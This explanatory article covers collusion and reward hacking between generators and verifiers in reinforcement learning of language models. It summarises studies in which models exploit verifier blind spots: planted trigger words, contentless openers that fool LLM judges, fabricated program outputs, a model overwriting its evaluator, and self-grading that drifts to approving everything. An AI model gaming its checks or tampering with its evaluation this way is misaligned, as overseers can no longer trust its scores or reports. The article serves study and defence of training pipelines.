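# Collusion between generators and verifiers in reinforcement learning, and how adversarial and asymmetric designs counter it

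## What does it mean for a generator and a verifier to collude?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it produces and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models apply it after a model has learned to write from a large amount of text, mostly to make it better at mathematics, programming and following instructions. The generator, which technical papers usually call the policy, is the model being trained, and it writes the answers. The verifier scores those answers, and it may be a fixed rule, a suite of software tests or another language model. The score is called the reward, and training has no other measure of whether an answer was good.

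A generator and a verifier collude when they adapt to each other in a way that raises the score without improving the answers. Ordinary training updates can cause this without any intent to collude.

### From a score to a change in the model

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) breaks one round of training into four steps. First, the generator receives a prompt, such as an algebra problem, and writes several answers, which differ because a language model picks its words partly by chance. Second, the verifier scores each answer, in the simplest case 1 for accept and 0 for reject. Third, a formula converts the scores into advantages, which measure how each answer did against the others for the same prompt. Finally, the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with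 a negative advantage less probable.

A widely used version of this is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

where $m$ is the average reward in the group and $s$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Suppose the generator writes four answers and the verifier accepts one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the accepted answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. If the verifier accepts three of the four, an accepted answer is worth only +0.58, and the lone reject takes −1.73. If it accepts all four, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Real groups are larger. The Chinese company DeepSeek sampled 64 answers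 per question in *DeepSeekMath* and 16 in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on the reasoning model that made this style of training popular. The full algorithm also limits how far a single update can move the model and penalises it for straying from a reference copy, but those brakes act on good changes and bad ones alike.

The right answer to the algebra problem isn't in the formula. It can influence training only through the verifier's scores, so GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong answers, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*. If the verifier drifts towards accepting everything, the average reward rises, but because advantages are relative, the generator loses the differences between answers that it was supposed to learn from.

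### What does the scoring

Gupta and Joshi, who reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors, group verifiers by what they compare an answer with. An answer checker extracts the final answer, standardizes its format and compares it with an answer key. An execution-based checker either runs a program on a set of inputs and checks the outputs (small automatic checks called unit tests) or passes a formal proof to proof-checking software. A model-based verifier is a language model that reads the answer and gives a verdict.

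The training of DeepSeek-R1 used all of these. Mathematics problems required a final answer in a marked box, which a rule compared with the answer key. A compiler and test cases checked solutions to competition programming problems. For general requests, responses were scored by reward models, which are language models trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer, or whether a response is safe. The DeepSeek team didn't use reward models for the reasoning tasks because it had seen them lead to reward hacking, in which the model being trained finds ways to score well without doing the task. As a precaution, it used preference-based rewards for general requests only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage.

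Despite that experience, researchers still use models as judges because most of what people ask of a language model has no answer key. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) takes complex instructions as its central case. A single prompt may combine a required format, forbidden words, a change of meaning and a substantive question, and a response can meet some of these demands while failing others. The method breaks the prompt into a checklist and has a model judge each item. In one example, the prompt requires exactly three bullet points and a mention of Paris, and bans the word "travel"; a response that meets two of the three requirements earns a reward of 2/3. This reward is model-based, meaning that the number used to steer training is the output of a learned model and reflects whatever quirks that model has.

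### False positives, false negatives and Youden's index

A verifier can err in two directions. A false positive is a wrong answer that it accepts; a false negative is a correct answer that it rejects. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that get through, and the false negative rate is the share of correct answers that do not. Youden's index combines them:

$$J = 1 - \text{FP rate} - \text{FN rate}$$

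$J$ is the share of correct answers the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. A perfect verifier has $J = 1$. At $J = 0$, the verifier accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so its verdicts carry no information about correctness. Below zero, it accepts wrong answers more often than right ones.

Gupta and Joshi collect measured rates from many studies, and three of them show how differently verifiers can fail. The first two rows below come from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The third comes from test data in which the wrong answers were synthetic corruptions, so it is not exactly comparable. The last column is calculated from the other two.

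| Verifier | FP rate | FN rate | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language-model verifier | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. For example, one that compares strings may reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2". Unit tests mostly err by accepting incorrect programs, because no finite set of inputs exposes every bug. Model judges also tend to accept wrong answers, though some tend to reject correct ones, as the last row shows. The two learned verifiers have similar values of $J$ but make different kinds of error. The language-model verifier is more worrying for collusion, because a wrong answer can inflate the reward only if the verifier accepts it.

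Why this index and not plain accuracy? A correct answer earns an average reward of $1 - \text{FN rate}$ and a wrong one an average of $\text{FP rate}$, so the gap between them is exactly $J$. Rad and colleagues carried that gap through the GRPO formula. Write $p$ for the probability that the generator answers a prompt wrongly, $\eta$ for the speed of learning and $\sigma(p)$ for the standard deviation of the rewards. In their idealised model, $p$ changes over time as

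$$\dot{p} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, as long as the generator sometimes gets the prompt right and sometimes wrong. Wrong answers therefore die out if $J$ is above zero and take over if it is below zero. For a given sign of $J$, the amount of noise affects only how fast this happens. Rad and colleagues tested this by randomly flipping rewards while training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python. As predicted, the model switched from learning to unlearning at $J = 0$.

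That result is reassuring for anyone with a mediocre verifier, but it needs two qualifications. First, real training runs end, and noise lowers the accuracy they reach by then. At $J = 0.3$, by Gupta and Joshi's account of the same experiments, the model finished at 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, against 20.8 with clean rewards. Second, Rad and colleagues remark in passing that the error rates may drift as the generator and verifier evolve together. Collusion is one form of this drift, and when the rates drift, the equation gives only the direction of learning at that moment.

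### Errors a generator can learn to trigger

The equation treats all wrong answers as alike. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) separates random errors from systematic ones. A random error occurs with a fixed probability that depends only on whether the answer is correct, so its rate stays constant throughout training. A systematic error depends on the answer's content. For example, the verifier might accept wrong answers that contain some keyword or are close to the right number. A generator can learn to produce that content, which changes the error rate.

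For example, a hypothetical verifier might accept every correct answer and reject every wrong one, except that it accepts wrong answers with a certain confident opening. At the start of training, 1% of wrong answers open that way, so the false positive rate is 1% and $J$ is 0.99, close to perfect. If the generator learns to open every answer that way, the false positive rate rises to 100% and $J$ falls to 0, even though the verifier's parameters haven't changed. The error rate depends on both the verifier and the answers it grades.

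Egashira and colleagues ran experiments much like this on arithmetic problems, using models of 1.7 and 7 billion parameters. They rigged the verifier to accept any answer containing a chosen word. With some words, performance collapsed almost completely, even though the false positive rate was very low at first. Gupta and Joshi cite related evidence from outside reinforcement learning, where a verifier without an answer key caught 68% of the wrong answers from weaker generators but only 17% of those from stronger ones.

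Many systematic errors are never exploited, though. Gupta and Joshi call a false positive exploitable if the generator can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models against real programming tests that were weak enough to let buggy code through, and the share of falsely accepted code did not grow. On average, the tests still separated correct code from incorrect code, and the generator apparently never found a way to reliably produce the particular bugs they missed. The number of false positives therefore isn't enough to predict whether training will inflate the reward, which depends on whether the generator can find the pattern behind them.

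### Collusion and its neighbours

Training reward is the score the verifier gives an answer during training. True reward is the score the answer would get from a judge who applied what the designer actually wants. A generator and a verifier collude when they adapt to each other in a way that raises training reward without raising true reward. This doesn't require intent.

The adaptation is mutual only if the verifier changes too. One reason to let it change is that a verifier trained on earlier answers may judge newer ones poorly. For that reason, *DeepSeekMath* included a variant of GRPO that periodically retrains the reward model on fresh answers from the generator, mixed with 10% of older data. Other designs train both roles in the same run, or use one set of weights for both, which avoids the need for a second model. Dash and colleagues describe how sharing weights changes the incentives.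 When the verifier is fixed, the generator can raise its reward only by writing answers that the verifier already scores highly. When the two share weights, the reward can also rise because the grading has become more permissive. This can happen even if nothing rewards permissiveness directly, because an update meant to improve the answers also changes the weights that do the grading.

Exploiting a fixed verifier differs from collusion because only the generator adapts. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, distinguish exploiting, in which the generator finds the blind spots of an unchanging verifier, from rewriting, in which training changes the verifier. The two often occur together, and freezing the verifier prevents only rewriting.

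A language model used as a judge may also favour text in its own style. Researchers can measure this bias in a single judge at a single moment, even if the judge has never taken part in training. Collusion may start from this bias, because a generator built from the same model writes in the favoured style from the first training step. But if the judge overrates its own style by a constant amount, the bias makes the reward too high without causing it to rise during training.

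Deliberate tampering with the reward channel differs from collusion. In tampering, the generator has access to its own evaluation system, such as files it can edit, and overwrites the tests. Gupta and Joshi treat such access as a separate way for errors to enter. In one of the studies they review, a small model that could overwrite its evaluator ended up with a hack rate of 99.9% while solving 1.2% of its programming problems. In collusion, the generator only writes answers, and the training procedure changes the verifier.

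Researchers have not agreed on these boundaries or on a name. Dash and colleagues describe "always-yes collapse", in which the verifier comes to approve nearly everything, and Chen and Pan describe "self-verifier capture" in models that generate images. "Permissiveness collapse" refers to generators and verifiers that train together until the checking grows lax. *V1* (2026) warns of an "Empty Solution Loop", in which the generator produces blank or trivially wrong solutions because the verifier can earn an easy reward by rejecting them, so the verifier's score is the one that inflates. *PROVE* (2026) does use the word "collusion", in a sense nearer to the everyday one, for language-model agents that check one another's work and gradually persuade themselves to relax the rule, learning from the reflections they write during the task.

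Joint training can also fail without inflating the reward. In one comparison in *CoVerRL* (2026), a verifier trained alongside its generator came to reject every solution, and accuracy fell from around 45% to almost zero. This failure falls outside the definition of collusion because the reward cannot rise when the verifier rejects everything.

### Splitting a rise in reward

Suppose the training reward has gone up over a run in which both roles changed. How much of the rise came from the new answers, and how much from the new grading? A little bookkeeping gives a first answer. The identity that follows is arithmetic introduced here for the purpose, and none of the papers above is its source. Write $A(\text{generator}, \text{verifier})$ for the number of answers, out of 100 from that generator, that the verifier accepts. Then

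$$
\begin{aligned}
&A(\text{new}, \text{new}) - A(\text{old}, \text{old}) \\
&\quad = [A(\text{new}, \text{old}) - A(\text{old}, \text{old})] + [A(\text{new}, \text{new}) - A(\text{new}, \text{old})]
\end{aligned}
$$

The quantity $A(\text{new}, \text{old})$ is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels and the equation always holds. The first bracket compares the new and old generators under the old verifier, and the second compares the new and old verifiers on the new generator's answers. To compute $A(\text{new}, \text{old})$, a developer has to save a copy of the old verifier and run it on the new answers. If the generator and verifier share weights, the developer has to keep an old copy of the whole model and use it only as a judge.

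Here is an invented case. Both generators answer the same 100 questions.

| Answers from | Graded by | Accepted | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old generator | Old verifier | 50 | 40 |
| New generator | Old verifier | 60 | 38 |
| New generator | New verifier | 90 | 38 |

Acceptances rose from 50 to 90. The change in the generator accounts for 10 of the 40 added acceptances (60 − 50), and the change in the verifier accounts for the other 30 (90 − 60). Training reward would rise sharply, even though the number of correct answers fell from 40 to 38.

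The generator's ten points may not be real improvement. The old verifier accepts more of the new answers either because more of them are right or because more of them hit its blind spots, and the bracket is the same in both cases. If correct answers had risen from 40 to 50, the gain would have been real, but in the table they fell to 38, so the generator got worse even though the old verifier accepted more of its answers. The generator's change widened the gap between acceptances and correct answers from 10 to 22, and the verifier's change then widened it to 52.

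A positive second bracket doesn't prove that anything has gone wrong either. If the old verifier had been rejecting correct answers because of their formatting, a better one would rightly accept more. The last column rules out that explanation here, because 38 answers were correct and 90 were accepted, so at least 52 of the accepted answers were wrong.

The split also depends on which model is changed first. If the new verifier would accept 65 of the old generator's answers, then changing the verifier first assigns 15 points to it and 25 to the generator. Neither order is the correct one, but the difference between them shows where the verifier changed most. Here the new verifier adds 15 acceptances on the old answers and 30 on the new ones, so it has become more lenient toward the new generator's answers in particular. When the verifier is frozen, the order doesn't matter, because the second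 bracket is zero and the generator accounts for the entire rise, whether or not its answers improved.

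## How can reward inflate when the verifier never changes?

When the verifier is frozen, meaning that its weights do not change during training, any rise in training reward comes from changes in the generator. Part of that rise may still be false, with no matching gain in true reward. To measure collusion in a co-trained pair, a researcher therefore has to compare the pair's gap between training reward and true reward with the gap that appears when the verifier is frozen. Chen and Pan's study of image generators includes a frozen-verifier run for comparison.

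### One false positive under GRPO

Suppose the generator writes four answers to a problem that is too hard for it. All four are wrong, but the verifier accepts one. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, so the accepted answer gets an advantage of about +1.73, the same as a correct answer would get and the largest possible in a group of four. Each of the others gets −0.58. A perfect verifier would have given four zeros, and the model would have learned nothing from the prompt.

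If the generator can reproduce whatever triggered the verifier's mistake, later groups will contain more answers with that trigger. Once all four answers contain it, they all receive full reward, so the prompt no longer provides any training signal, even towards the right answer. The scores are then the same as if the generator had mastered the problem.

### Random errors mostly cancel

If the verifier accepted a wrong answer by chance, similar answers will mostly score 0 the next time, and later updates will undo the one that reinforced it. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) measured how much of this noise training can tolerate. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write short Python programs, using three unit tests per problem. With probability $p$, they flipped every test result for a group of answers at once.

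Such a flip reverses the sign of every advantage in the group. If $A$ is the advantage without noise, the average advantage with noise is

$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

The false positive and false negative rates both equal $p$, so the factor $1-2p$ is Youden's index again. At $p = 0.2$, the average push keeps 60% of its strength and still points in the right direction. In the experiments, the model trained without noise scored 0.890 on held-out problems. The average drop in score was at most 1 percentage point with up to 20% noise and 2 points at 30%, but performance fell substantially at 40% and above.

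The title is broader than this evidence supports. The evaluation used only 90 held-out problems, and at 20% noise the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Flipping the results of individual answers did more harm than flipping those of whole groups. At a 10% rate, the best score was 0.864, against 0.900 without noise, though only two runs support that figure. Most important here, Plesner and colleagues redrew the noise each time the model attempted a problem, so the verifier made no consistent errors that the generator could learn to exploit.

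They also tried two real model judges, which predicted whether each test would pass without running the code. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the generator peaked at 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's own scores kept rising. This looks like the generator exploiting the judge, but each judge had only one run, and the two curves come from different sets of problems.

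### Planted errors, and which ones do damage

Egashira and colleagues introduced the verifier's blind spots themselves, so they knew what the generator could exploit. Their problems were sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can always solve correctly. They trained two models for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and varied only the verifier's errors between runs. The table gives the percentage of new problems that each model solved on a single attempt.

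| Verifier during training | Qwen3, 1.7B | OLMo3, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

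In the worst Qwen run, the score fell from 20.6% to 0.6%. Gupta and Joshi describe this as a fall from 85.6%, but that figure comes from a different model, trained with the error-free verifier. Training with the "python" trigger still did severe damage, cutting the share of problems Qwen could solve at least once in 16 attempts from 86.2% to 4.0%.

The word "python" did much more harm than "Certainly" because the generator learned a whole way of answering along with each word. With "Certainly", it opened with the word and then did mostly correct arithmetic. With "python", it wrote something resembling a program, made up its output and reported that as the answer.

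Egashira and colleagues capture the difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage. Take all the sampled answers $S_t$ that contain a trigger $t$, compute the advantage $A_i^*$ that an error-free verifier would have given each of them, and average:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} A_i^*$$

For instance, in a group of four answers with two correct, each correct answer has a true advantage of +1 and each wrong one has −1. $C$ is +1 if the trigger appears only in the two correct answers and −1 if it appears only in the two wrong ones. A positive $C$ means the trigger tends to appear in correct answers.

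To test the idea, they trained about 60 copies of the OLMo model, each with a different three-token phrase as the trigger. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes.) Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Answers containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
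| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

The first two phrases normally appear in correct working. Training made them more common, and true reward stalled because nearly every answer soon earned the maximum reward from the verifier. The third phrase comes from the prompt, and the generator learned to repeat the prompt instead of solving the problem. The fourth also came with worse answers on average, but it was rarer, and the generator stopped using it. Correct answers earn the same reward as triggered ones, so the two compete during training, and a trigger that is both rare and unhelpful tends to disappear.

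The outcome depends on the generator as well as the verifier. When Egashira and colleagues started from a Qwen model that had already learned to follow instructions, it never wrote "python" during training, so the same flaw did no harm. The size of the reward also matters. When the verifier rewarded the "python" trigger only half the time, neither model exploited it.

Fewer verifier errors don't always mean less damage. One version of the verifier accepted answers slightly above or below the correct number. Accepting near misses on only one side removed some false positives but made the results worse, apparently because the model learned to overestimate or underestimate.

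Generators also learn to avoid false negatives, but doing so still requires a correct answer, unlike triggering a false positive. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and its arithmetic then improved as usual, though later.

Using an error-free verifier for one step in ten mostly rescued the runs that would have stalled, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it for one step in two. Even then, the generator usually kept the trigger and combined it with correct working. Delay, plateau and collapse also appeared in a 32-billion-parameter model, so the effect isn't limited to very small models. However, the evidence comes from one arithmetic task with hand-made errors.

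### A judge that accepted empty answers

Real judges have blind spots that nobody planted. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one that was discovered when a training run collapsed. The judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, received the question, a reference answer and the generator's response, and decided whether the response matched the reference. The generator stopped solving problems and wrote only the kind of short opener that normally precedes a solution. Its responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. Gupta and Joshi report that a single opener eventually made up 94% of the outputs.

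The judge accepted responses that contained no answer, even though it was given the correct one. Other judges had the same weakness to varying degrees. Averaged over ten contentless responses and five sets of questions, the Qwen judge accepted 66.8% and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%. Larger judges were not reliably safer, though newer ones may do better. Generators can also exploit judges that grade against a rubric.

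Zhao and colleagues then trained replacement judges. They took 20,000 model-written responses, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled it wrong, and added these to 160,000 ordinary graded examples. The new judges accepted the ten contentless responses less than 1% of the time on average and remained about as accurate on normal answers. But this test used fixed inputs and did not train a generator against the new judges.

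In later work that Gupta and Joshi review, putting repaired judges back into training prevented all eight of the collapses that false positives had caused with the original judges. A new search then found inputs that the repaired judges still accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time. Retraining a judge on known exploits seems well worth doing, but it gives no assurance about undiscovered ones.

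### Selection alone can inflate a score

Reward can inflate without any training. In best-of-N selection, a generator writes $N$ candidates and the verifier keeps the one it scores highest. As $N$ grows, the winner's score is more likely to result from a verifier error.

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, work this out for the simple case in which the verifier's score and true quality both follow bell curves with correlation $\rho$. Measuring both in standard deviations above average,

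$$\mathbb{E}[\text{true quality of the winner}] = \rho \times \mathbb{E}[\text{verifier's score for the winner}]$$

With 1,000 candidates, the winner's score averages about 3.24. If $\rho$ is 0.5, its true quality averages 1.62, so half of the apparent gain is false. In this model, the winner's true quality rises with $N$, but more slowly than its score. True quality would fall only if errors clustered among the highest scorers.

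Their first experiment produced such a fall. Each of 60 tasks hid a four-step program built from six simple operations, such as doubling a number or adding one. A candidate's true reward was the share of eight test inputs on which its output matched the hidden program's. One verifier ran the candidates, and the other was a simple statistical model trained to predict the true reward from which operations a program contained and which pairs were adjacent. With one candidate, the true reward averaged 0.079 under both verifiers. As $N$ rose to 2,048, the true reward of the candidates selected by execution rose steadily to 0.831. The true reward of the learned verifier's selections peaked near $N = 512$ and then fell to 0.104, while the scores it gave them kept rising.

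A larger replication by the same researchers, with ten operations and about ten billion possible programs, did not reproduce the fall. The quality of the weak learned verifier's selections levelled off, while that of a stronger one's kept improving up to 4,096 candidates. So selection pressure doesn't always make a learned verifier harmful, at least at the pressures the researchers could apply.

They also used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter generator on real Python problems, with a frozen reward model that scored code only on its surface features and structure. Over 400 steps, the training reward rose from 0.442 to 0.615. The true reward, measured by running the tests, reached 0.617 partway through and then fell to 0.063 as the generator settled on fragments about 17 tokens long. Part of the fall may have another cause, because a generator rewarded by the actual tests also finished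 below its peak, dropping from 0.687 to 0.460.

In a parallel run, Reddy M and Karmakar refitted the same reward model every 25 steps, using real test results for a tenth of the recent answers. The generator finished with a true reward of 0.397, compared with 0.288 when a language-model judge supplied the labels instead. Each figure comes from a single run, but they suggest that updating a weak verifier can work better than freezing it, provided the updates use information from outside the training loop.

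### How an exploit spreads between prompts

The GRPO example followed one prompt, but updates from every prompt change the same weights. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) examine how this affects a wrong answer that the verifier accepts on some prompts and rejects on others.

The theoretical baseline is training that reaches the best trade-off between reward and closeness to the original model. Such training multiplies the probability of every accepted answer to a prompt by the same factor, so wrong answers that exploit the verifier keep the same share of the accepted answers. If a fifth of the accepted answers were wrong before training, a fifth are wrong afterwards.

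Real training departs from this because prompts affect one another. Let $V$ be the average reward, taken to be the same on every prompt. Where the verifier accepts the wrong answer, its reward is $1-V$ above average, and the update pushes it up. Where the verifier rejects it, its reward is $V$ below average, and the update pushes it down. If a share $u$ of the answer's occurrences fall on accepting prompts, the net push is

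$$u(1-V) - (1-u)V = u - V$$

The exploit spreads if $u$ exceeds the average reward $V$ and shrinks if $u$ is below it. With $u = 0.5$, a wrong answer spreads when the average reward is 0.3 and shrinks when it is 0.7. An answer that the verifier accepts on every prompt never shrinks for this reason. This is a simplified form of a result from Li and colleagues, which also weights each prompt by how strongly updates on it carry over to other prompts. They caution that other effects of about the same size can change whether the exploit spreads or shrinks.

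One test trained a tiny network on the 64 products of two numbers from 2 to 9. The verifier accepted one wrong answer per prompt in every condition, but the number of prompts sharing the same wrong answer varied. Initially, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. When every prompt had its own wrong answer, training cut that to 2.5%. When all 64 prompts shared one, it ended at 16% on average, though five of the ten runs finished below where they had started. With GRPO on groups of eight sampled answers, the shared error rose by 66 percentage points. Giving each prompt a separate copy of the network removed the effect of sharing a wrong answer.

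The direction also depended on the size of the training steps, and at the two largest settings even the unshared errors spread. Li and colleagues still suggest that whether errors are shared explains some of the conflict between published results, though they have not tested this hypothesis on language models. The bugs that slip past weak programming tests differ from problem to problem, which would fit the finding in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* that the proportion of falsely accepted code did not grow. The contentless openers that Zhao and colleagues found would be almost fully shared errors, because their judge accepted them on most questions.

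This affects which errors a developer should fix first. Li and colleagues gave one model both shared and scattered errors, then compared two repairs that removed equally many false positives. True accuracy after training was 98.7% when they removed the shared error and 90.9% when they removed the scattered ones. With larger training steps, the difference grew to 38 points. The training reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so a developer could not have used it alone to tell which repair was better.

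## What changes when the same model answers and grades?

A generator trained against a frozen verifier can find the verifier's blind spots but cannot change the verifier. That protection is lost when the same weights write and grade the answers, because every update also changes the grader. Developers accept this risk mainly to save computing power, since a self-grading model needs no second model running beside it. It also provides a reward even where no stronger judge exists. Chen and Pan trace the practice to *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), which used a model's evaluations of its own outputs as a training signal.

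### Shared blind spots and shared updates

Dash and colleagues give two reasons why self-grading tends to inflate reward. They call the first correlated priors. The generator and the grader start with the same learned habits, so the model is most likely to overrate the answers it writes most readily. For example, a model that miscounts words may write 80 when the prompt asks for 100, then miscount again and approve the result. Testing the grader on answers from other models could miss this problem, since the grader's accuracy matters only on answers that the current generator writes.

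The second reason is gradient coupling, the effect of shared weights described earlier. The reward can also rise because the same answers start to earn higher scores. This is the second term in the split of a reward rise, and it appears as progress in the training score.

An apparent safeguard is to treat each score as a fixed number when calculating the update, an operation called a stop-gradient. The update then contains no term that raises an answer's score by altering the grader. GRPO already treats its rewards this way, and Chen and Pan explain why it isn't enough. Let $\phi$ be the shared trainable weights, $\mathcal{J}$ the training objective and $\eta$ the step size. The update at step $k$ is

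$$\phi_{k+1} = \phi_k + \eta\,\nabla_\phi \mathcal{J}$$

The grader now runs on $\phi_{k+1}$, so its scores change even though the update was meant only to improve the answers. A standard first-order approximation, added here, shows by how much. If $R(y)$ is the grader's score for an answer $y$, then

$$\Delta R(y) \approx \eta\,\nabla_\phi R(y)\cdot\nabla_\phi \mathcal{J}$$

The product on the right is large when the weight changes that help the generator would also change the score of $y$. It would be zero if generating and grading depended on separate weights, but here they share the same ones.

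The product can be positive or negative, so this argument predicts that the grader will change, but not that it will become more lenient. One plausible explanation for leniency is that training makes certain answers more probable, and a model may be more likely to approve answers to which it assigns high probability. The experiments below don't test this guess.

### Always-yes collapse, and a repair

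Dash and colleagues trained Cohere's Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to follow instructions with checkable requirements, such as a word limit or a forbidden keyword. They measured true performance on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements of this kind that a rule-based program can grade. During training, the model graded its own responses against a checklist, without seeing the program's grades.

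Without safeguards, the model's IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400, while the reward it gave itself rose. This fits the always-yes collapse described earlier.

A separate experiment gives a rough idea of how much of the 19-point loss came from the grader changing. When Dash and colleagues used the untrained starting model as a fixed judge, the generator scored 73.83% after 200 steps, almost exactly where it began. The starting model was therefore too weak a judge to improve the generator, but it did no visible damage while its weights were fixed. The comparison is loose because the self-grading run lasted twice as long and the two runs were not designed to be compared.

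The repair, Soft-SVeRL, adds several safeguards to each training step. The earlier prompt about Paris can illustrate them. It requires exactly three bullet points and the city's name, and it bans the word "travel". Suppose the response names Paris and avoids "travel" but has four bullet points.

1. **The model votes several times on each item.** With eight votes, it might say Yes 3 times for the bullet points, 8 times for Paris and 7 times for avoiding "travel". An item passes if at least 75% of the votes are Yes, so two of the three pass here. A response that passes every item earns a reward of 1. Any other response earns the share it passed, scaled by a fixed factor.
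2. **The model also trains as a grader on labelled examples.** Each consists of a prompt, a response, one checklist item and a known verdict, and the model earns a reward for matching the verdict. These labels act as an anchor, because they come from outside the loop.
3. **Some of its own recent responses join those examples.** Items with at least 75% Yes votes receive the label Yes, and items with at most 37.5% receive the label No. The training set omits anything in between. In the example, the bullet-point item is labelled No and the other two Yes.
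4. **A penalty lowers the rate of Yes votes on failed responses.** It applies to checklist items that received at least one Yes vote in a response that did not pass everything.

The combined objective is

$$\mathcal{J} = \mathcal{J}_{\text{gen}} + \lambda_v\,\mathcal{J}_{\text{ver}} - \lambda_p\,\mathcal{J}_{\text{part}}$$

where $\mathcal{J}_{\text{gen}}$ is the reward for the answers, $\mathcal{J}_{\text{ver}}$ is the reward for grading in line with the labels, and $\mathcal{J}_{\text{part}}$ is the Yes rate on the failed responses. The weights $\lambda_v$ and $\lambda_p$ set the strength of the two safeguards.

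The labelled examples mainly address the shared blind spots, and the penalty counters the drift towards approval. But the penalty, as the published algorithm defines it, also applies to correct approvals. It covers all three items in the Paris example, including the mention of Paris, which deserved its Yes votes. This may partly explain why a strong penalty did worse than a weak one. Dash and colleagues suggest that too large a penalty suppresses the positive verdicts that the generator needs.

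The results below are from IFEval. All the trained models used checklists written by DeepSeek-R1, except in the last row.

| Source of the reward | Training steps | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 0 | 73.89 |
| Itself: labelled examples, 3 votes, penalty weight 0.5 | 100 | 74.77 |
| Itself: the same, penalty weight 0.1 | 100 | 75.56 |
| Itself: recent responses added, 3 votes | 100 | 76.27 |
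| Itself: recent responses added, 8 votes | 100 | 77.02 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, a separate model | 500 | 84.20 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a separate model | 500 | 85.00 |
| Rule-based program | 500 | 88.92 |

The self-grading model gained about 3 points and the models with separate judges gained 10 or 11, but the second group trained for five times as long. Run length probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since the models with separate judges had already reached 82.41% and 84.00% at 200 steps. A more serious problem is that the repaired runs stopped at step 100, whereas the unrepaired run had reached its low point by step 400. The table therefore shows that the safeguards allow some early learning, but not that they prevent collapse in a long run. Dash and colleagues list longer training among what remains to be tested.

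The small differences between the self-grading rows also need careful interpretation. If IFEval counts whole prompts, three-quarters of a point is about four prompts. Going from three votes to eight averages out noise, but it also changes what the 75% threshold requires. With three votes, an item passes only if all three are Yes, while with eight it can pass with two No votes.

### Exploiting and rewriting, pulled apart

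The Soft-SVeRL runs do not show how much harm comes from the generator finding the grader's blind spots and how much from the grader itself changing. Chen and Pan call these exploiting and rewriting, and they designed an experiment to separate them. They used unified visual generators, models that both draw images and answer questions about them. Such a model can judge its own picture from the latent, a compact numerical form of the image, before converting it into pixels. The reward is how strongly the model tends to answer "Yes" when asked whether the picture matches the prompt.

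The main model, Scale-RAE, has about 3.9 billion parameters. Training left its original weights fixed and updated small add-on sets of weights called adapters. In the shared condition, the judge used the adapters as they changed, while in the frozen condition it used only the original weights. The generator's training updated the same adapters in both conditions, so only the judge differed.

They also varied the kind of judge. The semantic judge asked whether the image matched the prompt. The control, a denoising judge, added noise to the latent and measured how well the model could remove it, which is a weak indicator of whether the image matches the prompt. Each of the four combinations was run five times with different random seeds, for 2,000 steps per run. The benchmark columns below show the change from the starting model on GenEval, which tests whether images contain the right objects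 in the right arrangement. Diversity measures how much images for the same prompt vary, scaled so that the starting model is 1.

| Judge | Weights the judge used | GenEval (points) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Frozen | −7.6 | 0.91 |
| Semantic | Shared | −9.4 | 0.85 |
| Denoising | Frozen | −0.3 | 0.60 |
| Denoising | Shared | −0.2 | 0.56 |

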